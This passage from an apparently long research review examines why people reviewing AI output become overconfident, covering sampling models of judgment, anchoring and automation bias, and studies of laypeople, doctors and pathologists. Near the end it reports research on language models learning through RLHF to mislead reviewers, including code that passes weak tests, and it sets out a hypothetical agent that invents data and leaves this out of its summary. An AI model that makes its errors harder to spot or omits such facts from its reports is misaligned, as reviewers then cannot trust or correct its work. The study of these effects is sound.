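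*The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation* gives evidence against the conjecture that confidence comes from a few remembered cases. The researchers asked people to recall the numbers in a sequence and to evaluate the sequence. The average of the full sequence predicted the group's evaluations better than the average of the numbers people recalled, and what each person recalled mattered only when they did the recall task immediately before the evaluation. A reviewer's sense that an AI is "usually fine" may therefore reflect hundreds of outputs, even if the reviewer can recall only five.

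### Pulling extreme estimates toward the middle

Treating the frequency in a tiny sample as the true probability gives absurd estimates that hardly anybody believes. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) gives the example of someone at a village fair who wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stand. If they imagine one throw and it succeeds, their estimate would be 100%. If they have played the lottery every week and never won, they would estimate their chance of winning at 0%.

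Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for this by combining their sample with a general-purpose prior. In the model, the estimated probability of an event is

(*a* + successes)/(*n* + *a* + *b*),

where *n* is the number of samples and "successes" counts those in which the event happens. The numbers *a* and *b* represent the prior, and work as if the person had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. The uniform prior sets both to 1. For the reviewer with five clean outputs, where the event is an error, that gives (1 + 0)/(5 + 1 + 1), or the 14% in the table.

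Statisticians disagree about which prior best represents knowing nothing. Setting *a* and *b* to one half, a choice known as Jeffreys' prior, gives 8% for the same five outputs. As *a* and *b* approach zero, the estimate approaches the face-value answer of 0%, so naive estimation is an extreme case of the same formula. The practical question is how strong a prior people use.

With any symmetric prior, such as the uniform one, the formula pulls estimates toward 50%, and more strongly for smaller samples. The conjecture depends on the opposite effect. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer with a uniform prior who remembers five random outputs would estimate, on average, that it is right 82% of the time, so small samples would make such reviewers too cautious about a reliable AI.

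People's probability judgments do tend to avoid the extremes. In experiments, they usually overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, as the model predicts. The pattern has another possible explanation, however. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people count the relevant cases in memory but misread each one with a small probability *d*, taking some events for non-events and vice versa. If the true proportion is *p*, the average estimate is then

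*p* + *d* − 2*dp*.

When *p* is low, non-events far outnumber events, so more non-events are misread as events than the reverse, and the estimate comes out too high. With *d* = 1/7 and *p* = 5%, the formula gives 18%, which is exactly equal to the average estimate of the reviewer with a uniform prior and five samples.

The two accounts can agree on the average but differ on the effect of experience. A prior matters less as the sample grows, so the reviewer's estimate falls from 14% to about 2% with 50 clean outputs in mind. The bias that Costello and Watts describe would remain, because having more cases to read does not make misreading less frequent. Under either account, people who recall a few random cases would be too doubtful of an AI that is usually right.

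### When one thought leads to the next

So far each sample has been independent of the others, but what a reviewer imagines usually depends on what they imagined just before. A reviewer of the discount-code change who imagines a customer buying shoes with a 10% code will probably next imagine something similar, perhaps a customer buying a coat. The reviewer may take a long time to think of a customer who enters two codes at once.

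Zhu, Sundh and colleagues build this into a model of judgment in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*. "Autocorrelated" means that successive samples resemble each other. Their main example is a person who glimpses a cloud of 24 dots and has to say whether there were more than 25. The person thinks of one possible number, then another close to it, and so on, spending more time on numbers that fit what they saw. The first number is often whatever they were just considering, such as the 25 in the question. The same mechanism could make a reviewer start from the AI's answer.

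In this model, people choosing between two answers draw samples until one answer leads by a set number. Their confidence is the share of samples that support the chosen answer, adjusted by a prior as in the Bayesian Sampler. Suppose the required lead is two samples and the prior is uniform. Someone whose first two samples agree stops there and is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 75% sure. Someone who needs 100 samples to get two ahead, with 51 against 49, is only 51% sure.

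Since each sample takes time, the model predicts that people will be more confident in their quick decisions than in their slow ones. This pattern appears in experiments when the instructions stay the same. When the instructions emphasise accuracy instead of speed, people become both slower and more confident, because they set a higher threshold. A fast, confident approval rests on few samples, but the reviewer was not necessarily careless, since their first thoughts may simply have agreed. Zhu and colleagues use the small number of samples to explain another experimental finding, that people's highest confidence ratings carry less information about their accuracy than standard theory predicts.

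The earlier driver, who chooses between a bridge and a tunnel by imagining possible states of the roads, can illustrate how confident someone who stops in this way should be. The following figures apply the model's stopping rule, with a threshold of two and a uniform prior, but assume for simplicity that the samples are independent.

| Chance that the better route is faster today | Chance that the driver is right | Driver's average confidence |
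|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 70% |
| 70% | 64% | 71% |
| 80% | 76% | 72% |
| 95% | 95% | 74% |

The driver's confidence hardly changes with the difficulty of the decision, so it is too high for hard decisions and too low for easy ones. If every degree of difficulty were equally common, the two errors would cancel exactly, because a uniform prior assumes that mix. If most decisions were hard, the driver would be overconfident overall. For reviewers, the hard decisions would be outputs with faults so subtle that the reviewer's knowledge barely favours one verdict over the other.

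Similar samples make overconfidence more likely. In the extreme case, the second thought always repeats the first, so the driver always stops after two samples and is 75% sure, but has really drawn only one. As calculated earlier, one sample makes the driver right 67% of the time on average across the same mix of difficulties. The extra 8 points of confidence come entirely from counting the same thought twice.

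In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the samples were so similar that 30 of them held about as much information as five independent ones, but the formula for confidence counts all 30 in full. A reviewer who thinks of a dozen ordinary purchases may feel they have considered a dozen possibilities when they have tested little more than one or two. The model does not explain why anybody would be 99% sure after a few thoughts, because with a uniform prior, that level of confidence takes 98 samples in a row on the same side.

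### Rare faults and clean records

Experiments on "decisions from experience" come closer to how a reviewer gets to know an AI. A participant sees two boxes on a screen, each of which pays out different amounts with probabilities the participant isn't told. They can click on either box as often as they like to see what it pays, for free, and when they feel confident enough, they choose one box for a single draw with real money. *Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) reports that people usually draw about seven times from each box, although each draw takes only a few seconds.

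With so few draws, people often miss rare outcomes. In one of the experiments that Hertwig and Pleskac discuss, participants never saw the rare outcome in 50.3% of trials. Even when people draw more often, they are more likely to see too few rare events than too many. If an event has a 10% probability and someone draws ten times, they have a 35% chance of never seeing it, a 39% chance of seeing it exactly once, and a 26% chance of seeing it more than once.

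People give rare outcomes too little weight in their choices when they learn about the boxes in this way, but too much when researchers describe the same probabilities in words and numbers. This contrast limits the proposal by Lieder and colleagues that people think of extreme events more often than their probability warrants. Someone who has read a report about an AI deleting customer records may overestimate the danger, while someone who knows the AI only from working with it and has never seen this happen may underestimate it.

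Small samples also make differences look larger than they are. One box might pay $32 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, while another always pays $3. On average the first is worth $3.20, 20 cents more than the second. But a person who draws seven times from each may well see seven zeros from the first box and seven payments of $3 from the second. The second box then seems better by $3, which is 15 times the true difference and in the wrong direction. In the original experiment on such choices, participants saw a difference larger than the true one in 81% of cases. Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that people stop drawing early partly because this exaggeration makes the choice feel easy.

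Their explanation draws on a distinction the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky made in 1992 between the strength of evidence and its weight. If someone flips a coin to find out whether it favours heads, the strength of the evidence is the proportion of heads and its weight is the number of flips. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people's confidence depends more on strength than on weight.

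For a reviewer, strength is how good the AI's record looks, and weight is how many outputs the record covers. Suppose one AI has produced five outputs, all of them right, and another has produced 100, of which 97 were right. With a uniform prior, the chance that the error rate is below the break-even level of 7.5% is 37% for the first AI and 95% for the second. A reviewer who goes by strength alone would still trust the first AI more, because its record is perfect.

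People do not ignore weight completely. Differences look largest after one or two draws, so people would stop there instead of going on to seven if only strength mattered to them. Small samples also serve them fairly well in these tasks. Hertwig and Pleskac report that, across 1,000 randomly generated pairs of boxes, choosing the box with the higher average after seven draws from each would pick the better one 81% of the time. But that figure counts all mistakes equally, whatever their severity, and the pairs were not designed to feature rare disasters, so it offers little reassurance about an AI whose occasional errors are serious.

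### What has to be added to a small sample

A few random cases do not by themselves make people overconfident on average. Overconfidence also depends on how people use those cases, and the models include several possible ways this could happen. For example, people may find a clean record convincing however short it is, as the naive sampler does with five outputs. They may also count a string of similar thoughts as if each were new evidence.

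Another possibility is that the reviewer starts with a favourable prior and sees too few outputs to correct it. For example, a reviewer might expect an AI to be wrong 1% of the time and give that belief as much weight as 100 earlier outputs. If the true error rate is 5%, five more outputs will hardly change the reviewer's estimate. Even 100 more outputs, five of them wrong, would raise it only to 3%.

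A reviewer who approves an error and never hears about it again will probably remember that output as a success. The calculations so far have ignored this by assuming that the reviewer knows which of the remembered outputs were right. If the AI errs 5% of the time, and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors and never rejects a right output, only 2% of the remembered outputs will seem to have been wrong. The chance of recalling five outputs that all seem right then rises from 77% to 90%. Recalling more cases would not help, because a larger sample only brings the reviewer's estimate closer to 2%.

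The experiments behind these models used country populations, clouds of dots and boxes of money. None had people reviewing AI output, so applying the models to reviewers is an inference. An experiment could distinguish some of the explanations by showing reviewers either five or 50 outputs from the same AI, all verified as correct, and asking how often they expect it to err. Reviewers who take the record at face value would say 0% in both cases, while those who follow the Bayesian Sampler with a uniform prior would say 14% after five outputs and 2% after 50.

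## How seeing the AI's answer steers the check

In the experiment on country populations, people judged someone else's range more accurately than their own, apparently because they compared it with countries they had recalled themselves. Reviewers of AI output have the same advantage only if the AI's answer doesn't influence what they recall and look up. But they usually see the answer first, and it can affect which cases come to mind, where they look and how they read an ambiguous result. When it does, extra checks provide less evidence than they seem to.

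### Counting the same answer twice

Suppose an AI that is right 75% of the time tells a reviewer that a contract is void. A reviewer who knows no contract law should put the odds that this is correct at 3 to 1. The reviewer then reads three textbook passages that each fit "void" and "valid" equally well, so the odds should not change. But if the reviewer has the AI's answer in mind and reads each passage as favouring "void" by 2 to 1, the odds become 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 to 1, or 96%. In effect, the reviewer has counted the AI's answer four times, once when the AI gave it and once more with each passage.

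The answer can also affect where the reviewer looks. In the discount-code example, a reviewer who read four of the ten functions, picked at random, and found no fault could go from 90% sure to about 94% sure. Suppose the reviewer instead reads the four functions that the agent's summary describes as important. The agent took more care over those, so if the change has a fault, there is only a 10% chance that it is in one of them. Finding no fault there justifies going from 90% sure to only about 91%, even though the reviewer has read as much code and probably feels as reassured.

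Seeing the AI's answer also limits what repeated checks can achieve. Three independent checks that each find 40% of errors would together find 78% (1 − 0.6³). If all three follow the AI's reasoning, they may find the same 40%, with the second and third adding nothing new.

Reviewers can still give weight to the AI's answer. If the AI is right three times in four, its answer is good evidence, often better than anything a non-expert could find alone. But reviewers make a mistake if they let the answer influence how they interpret other evidence and then treat that evidence as independent support.

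### Anchoring, confirmation and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish several biases that could have this effect. Suppose an AI puts a customer's refund at £480, when the right figure is £400.

*Anchoring* can lead a reviewer who works out the refund independently to start near £480, adjust downwards and stop at £450, even if they have no particular faith in the AI. In the autocorrelated sampler, for instance, this happens because the first thought is the number on the screen and each later thought resembles the one before it.

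In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the bias as a tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief and to disregard or undervalue information that conflicts with it. A reviewer who believes that £480 is right, whether or not that belief came from a machine, finds the rule that produces £480 and skips the exception that would reduce it.

In automation bias, a reviewer gives an answer such as £480 extra weight because software produced it. Researchers can test for this by presenting the same answer under different source labels. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Whether the label named a human or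 an AI also made no clear difference in the code review experiment by Singh and colleagues. Much of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

A single false approval can involve all three biases. Most experiments record only the final verdict, so they can show that a wrong answer misled people but not how. To separate the biases, experimenters also need to know what people believed before they saw the answer and what they looked up afterwards.

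### Questioning a chatbot

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language, so most participants knew little about them. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and gave a new probability. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question. Each person received three questions that the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and one that it had answered wrongly.

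The probability that participants assigned to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all of the model's answers. Telling some of them about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of those, an estimated detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have failed to accept roughly 100 of the model's 576 right answers, more than they gained by catching wrong ones. About 80% of the answers they accepted were right, a modest improvement on the model's 75% accuracy.

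Even the 37.5% figure overstates how well participants checked the model. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 12, participants had mostly been lucky, for example by entering the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, had put the right answer together from its replies to several questions, or both. Those 40 are about a fifth of all the questions on which the model had been wrong. This way of checking depends on the model being inconsistent, and would fail with a model that makes the same mistake every time.

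Before the conversation, half of the participants had to read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This was meant to counter confirmation bias by making them consider that the other answer might be right. These participants multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3, compared with 5 for the others. For someone who knows nothing about the subject, an answer that is right 75% of the time justifies multiplying the odds by 3.

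Participants who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The planned tests found no significant benefit, and participants who had read both arguments gave worse probabilities. Their Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better).

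The two results are compatible because the model was usually right. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. If an AI is right 75% of the time, someone who is 80% sure of every answer scores 0.19, and someone who is 60% sure scores 0.21. If the AI is right only half the time, the scores are 0.34 and 0.26, so the less confident person does better. Reading both arguments has a somewhat similar effect, making scores slightly worse when the AI is right and better when it is wrong.

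### Twenty minutes of research

People may have deferred to the model because they had nothing else to consult. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants search the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions in similar fields over several weeks, for $17.50 per question. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a third. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions.

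After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to research. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer.

Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues show this rise in a graph, without stating its size. The averages they report do allow a rough estimate of the whole change, from the first probability to the last. Let *r* be the average shift towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, and *w* the shift when it was wrong, both measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Among participants without guidance, the average shift towards the correct answer was 1.17, and the shift towards GPT-4's answer was 0.72 larger when it was right than when it was wrong. Therefore

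0.75*r* − 0.25*w* = 1.17 and *r* − *w* = 0.72,

which gives *r* ≈ 1.98 and *w* ≈ 1.26. The odds that participants gave to GPT-4's answer rose about sevenfold when it was right and three and a half times when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would have ended at 88% for a right answer and 78% for a wrong one. The figures for participants with guidance give almost the same *w*, 1.25.

Research therefore helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but seldom enough to change their verdict. Becoming more confident in a wrong answer may not be a mistake. A reviewer who searches carefully and finds no error should be more confident than before, and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a search would expose 10 of the 25 errors. After a search that finds nothing, the reviewer should be 83% sure, since 75 of the remaining 90 answers are right. The reviewer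 will then also be 83% sure of the 15 wrong answers that the search missed, up from 75%.

Averaged over all 25 wrong answers, however, the reviewer's confidence should fall from 75% to 50%, because it drops to zero for the 10 exposed errors. Any search should likewise lower people's confidence in wrong answers on average, if they weigh their findings correctly. In the experiment, research raised that confidence, so participants must have overestimated their chance of finding an error, read neutral material as support, or found misleading sources.

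Participants' own explanations suggest that the first two played a part. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, quotes participants who became surer of wrong answers. One "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". Finding no such reasoning is evidence for option A only if the participant's search would probably have found it if it existed. Another participant admitted to not understanding the legal question and leaned towards the AI because it is usually right, which is deference rather than a misreading of evidence.

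Research still raised confidence in wrong answers among the last 39 participants, even though they could earn $15 for each right answer, a far larger incentive than the bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment.

Guidance from GPT-4 on what to check did not help participants resist its wrong answers. Half of them received a list of six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its own answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, it usefully suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options. But experts who examined the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants with guidance moved as far towards wrong answers as the others did, and less far towards right ones. The extra reading may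 have distracted them, and something missing from a model's answer may also be missing from the checks it suggests.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as the rest, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 in the group that saw the answers without guidance. Anyone who always agreed with GPT-4 would score exactly 75%, so seeing its answers seems to have pulled strong and weak researchers towards the same score, which would help the weakest reviewers and hold back the best. This comparison can't establish that, because the group that saw no answers had only ten people and they were not randomly assigned.

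Reviewers do better when they have knowledge that the AI lacks. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chatbot outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, participants did best when they asked the chatbot nothing, and that those who were right had sent fewer messages on average than those who were wrong (4.5 against 5.6). They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. In either case, the team's advantage shrinks as models gain all the knowledge their reviewers have.

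### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

Doctors' expert knowledge ought to make them harder to mislead. The best-known test of this is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image was a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

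*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 20 radiology residents, doctors training as specialists. They read descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. The wrong estimates were typically 41 percentage points away from the right ones.

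| Participants | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77% | 45% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 91% | 89% |

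Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected the advanced residents almost completely, while the very experienced radiologists still made many mistakes. The tasks may explain the difference. The residents could compare the estimate with findings already described in words, whereas the radiologists had to interpret an image, where a suggestion can change what a faint shadow seems to be. Consistent with this, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Advanced residents also recognised the bad estimates, typically rating their confidence in them at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage residents. With only ten residents in each group, the near-perfect protection may partly be luck.

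The gaps in the table overstate the harm that wrong suggestions do, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. If right suggestions help doctors, part of each gap comes from that help. Measuring the harm requires a baseline in which doctors get no suggestion. The same review describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had such a baseline, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

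In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but a random draw determined whether the doctor saw its suggested diagnoses and questions. When the assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 39% of those where it was hidden.

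About 70% of the agreement with the AI's errors would therefore have occurred anyway, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the AI. The remaining 17 percentage points are the best estimate of the assistant's influence, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Counting how often people agree with a wrong AI includes these shared mistakes. The assistant helped overall, since doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

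In these experiments the AI gave a wrong answer, and doctors who followed it made errors of commission. Sánchez also describes a study of errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks while researchers tracked their eyes. Without the marks, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed. With the marks, they found a median of only 39%. Wrong marks also changed where they looked. Readers thus seem to treat a missing mark as a sign that an area needs no attention. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

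Knowing about the problem does not necessarily prevent it. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than colleagues whose suggestions had no planted errors. The course may still have helped, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

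Doctors do not always follow the AI, however. In another trial, 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done much better by adopting its answers. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that some doctors dismissed correct suggestions because they contradicted their first impression. Making reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer could therefore protect them from its errors but also make them slower to accept its corrections.

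### A chatbot that left no trace

Most of these experiments used invented cases, and no patient depended on the result. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same influence in two Chinese hospitals. Before seeing a specialist, some patients answered questions from a chatbot, which then wrote a report with their medical history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Others went straight to the specialist. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients and involved 111 specialists, who spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations with patients who had used the chatbot on their own were 29% shorter.

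Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists had copied from the reports, which should have made their notes on these patients differ from their notes on the others. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in any of five areas, including diagnosis, tests and treatment. They regard this as compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

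The result is evidence against wholesale copying but provides little evidence about false approvals. Nobody planted errors in the reports. If 5% of them contained a wrong diagnosis and specialists accepted half of those, only 2.5% of the notes would change, and a classifier looking for a general difference in style or content would probably miss it. The classifier also couldn't detect a copied correct diagnosis if the specialist would have written the same thing anyway. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 67% of cases and rarely conflicted with it, since the specialist had left that part of the notes blank in most of the other cases. The trial cannot show how much of this agreement came from reading the report.

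Specialists thought that the reports had some influence. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. But they could also question and examine the patient, which in a few minutes gave them evidence that did not come from the AI. Recchia and colleagues' participants had struggled to find such evidence in 20 minutes online.

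### When training changes the errors

Training a model on human approval rewards the errors that reviewers tend to miss, so it can change which errors the model makes.

This can lower the detection rate even if nothing misleading is going on. Suppose an AI produces 100 wrong answers, 50 with obvious faults and 50 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones, or 50 errors in total. Training then eliminates 40 of the obvious faults. Reviewers now catch 8 of the 10 remaining obvious faults and 10 of the 50 subtle ones, so the detection rate drops from 50% to 30%. The AI has improved, and false approvals have fallen from 50 to 42, but anyone who still assumes a 50% detection rate will be too confident in each approval.

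It would be worse if training turned obvious faults into subtle ones. Of 100 subtle faults, reviewers would catch 20 and approve 80. The AI would make as many errors as before but seem to have improved, because reviewers would approve more of its work.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported something like this second case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on human approval. They had people judge output from before and after this training for two small language models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of several thousand words. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write tests and run it. None of the reviewers knew which version of the model had produced the output.

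For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two kinds of reward, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. The table shows how often reviewers accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
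|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, and reviewers did not become lazier. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). On the reading questions, they also said they were completely certain of more wrong answers.

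The programming result shows that training can produce errors that reviewers' checks miss. In a pilot study, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, as a convenient stand-in for human approval. After training, some of the model's faulty programs passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied even more on tests. Adding more tests of the same simple kind then did little to help them find errors.

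Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has also happened in commercial systems.

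The criticism is about how the models came to write as they did. It doesn't change the finding that people approved far more wrong outputs from one version of a model than from another, on the same questions and with at least as much effort. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for the next. But whether ordinary training makes errors harder to see, and by how much, is much less certain than the original figures suggest.

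The same incentive could affect what an agent leaves out of its reports. Suppose the agent that added discount codes could not find the shop's list of valid codes, so it made one up. If it mentions this in its summary, the reviewer will check the list and probably reject the change. If it reports only that discount codes now work, the reviewer has no particular reason to check the list. The screening readers similarly looked less closely where the AI had marked nothing. Reviewers who reject the change when the agent discloses the made-up list, but approve the same code when it doesn't, reward the omission.

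## What time pressure, workload and long outputs do

Reviewers might catch more of an AI's omissions if they had longer to look. The first link of the conjecture is that people with less time, or more to read, check fewer parts of an output. To test this, researchers have to vary the time or the amount of reading and measure how that affects what people check, what they accept and how sure they feel. Most such experiments measure only one or two of these.

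### Logic puzzles with a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy, speed and reliance, but not confidence. Their 316 online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, which participants used to work out which medicine treated the most symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine for about 60% of the aliens. For 20% it recommended a second-best medicine that also worked, and for 20% a wrong one.

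All participants worked for 20 minutes. About half saw a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. It turned orange, then red, as the time ran out, but they could continue past the limit. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best | Average score |
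|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown at the start, no timer | 76 | 41% | 0.77 |
| AI's answer shown at the start, timer | 41 | 59% | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79 | 36% | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, timer | 55 | 44% | 0.76 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer at the start were faster than those who gave their own answer first, but they also followed more of the AI's bad recommendations. Another group got a random mix of the two arrangements and some puzzles without AI. Under time pressure, this group took 43 seconds when the AI's answer came at the start and 66 seconds when it came after their own.

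People followed many more bad recommendations but scored almost as well, partly because the recommendations were bad for only 40% of the aliens. A rise of 18 percentage points in following them therefore affects only about 7% of the puzzles. A second-best medicine earned half a point and a wrong one earned nothing, so the extra copying would have lowered the average score by between 0.04 and 0.07 if people would otherwise have found the best medicine every time. The actual drop was 0.03, so some of the extra copying must have replaced answers that were no better, or people must have gained by following more of the good recommendations. The overreliance figure also combines accepting a second-best medicine that works with accepting one that doesn't, which is a worse mistake.

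Participants who saw the AI's answer at the start also scored faster with the timer, at about 1.1 points a minute compared with 0.6 without it. By the cost-of-checking model, they were therefore right to check less, at least where a mistake loses no more than a point.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues turned the timer on and off every five minutes for the same 159 people. The timer did not significantly increase overreliance among those who saw the AI's answer at the start. People who had worked under the timer kept working fast after it was gone. A team that rushes its reviews before a deadline might also keep rushing afterwards, though the experiment followed people for only 20 minutes of work.

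### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the estimates with a real AI system's predictions on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

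The percentage matters because some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had given a right estimate alone gave a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. The rate must be higher than 7% among cases where the expert had been right alone and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where the expert had been wrong alone or the AI was right. Some of the 38 changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, because no expert made both sets of estimates without AI.

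The AI's correct predictions fixed only 29 estimates, so by this measure it did slightly more harm than good. But it reduced the estimates' average distance from the true percentage, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. There were 19 overturned judgments with the countdown and 19 without. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, which Rosbach and colleagues take as a sign that time pressure made the bias more severe. With 19 widely varying cases on each side, the difference could easily be chance.

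The evidence on anchoring is firmer because it uses nearly all the estimates. On average, experts moved 48% of the way from their own earlier estimate to the AI's prediction without the countdown and 54% of the way with it, a small but statistically significant difference. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI prediction of 40% would end up at about 30% without the countdown and 31% with it. Giving an independent adviser about half the weight is often sensible, so these figures do not by themselves show that the experts deferred too much. However, the experts also moved towards inaccurate predictions, though less far.

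Rosbach and colleagues also asked the experts to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The average was 3.3 without AI and 3.6 with it, and experts tended to be more confident in estimates where they had relied more on the AI. Experts with more years of experience relied on it less.

### When hurry favours the machine

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied on it more when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

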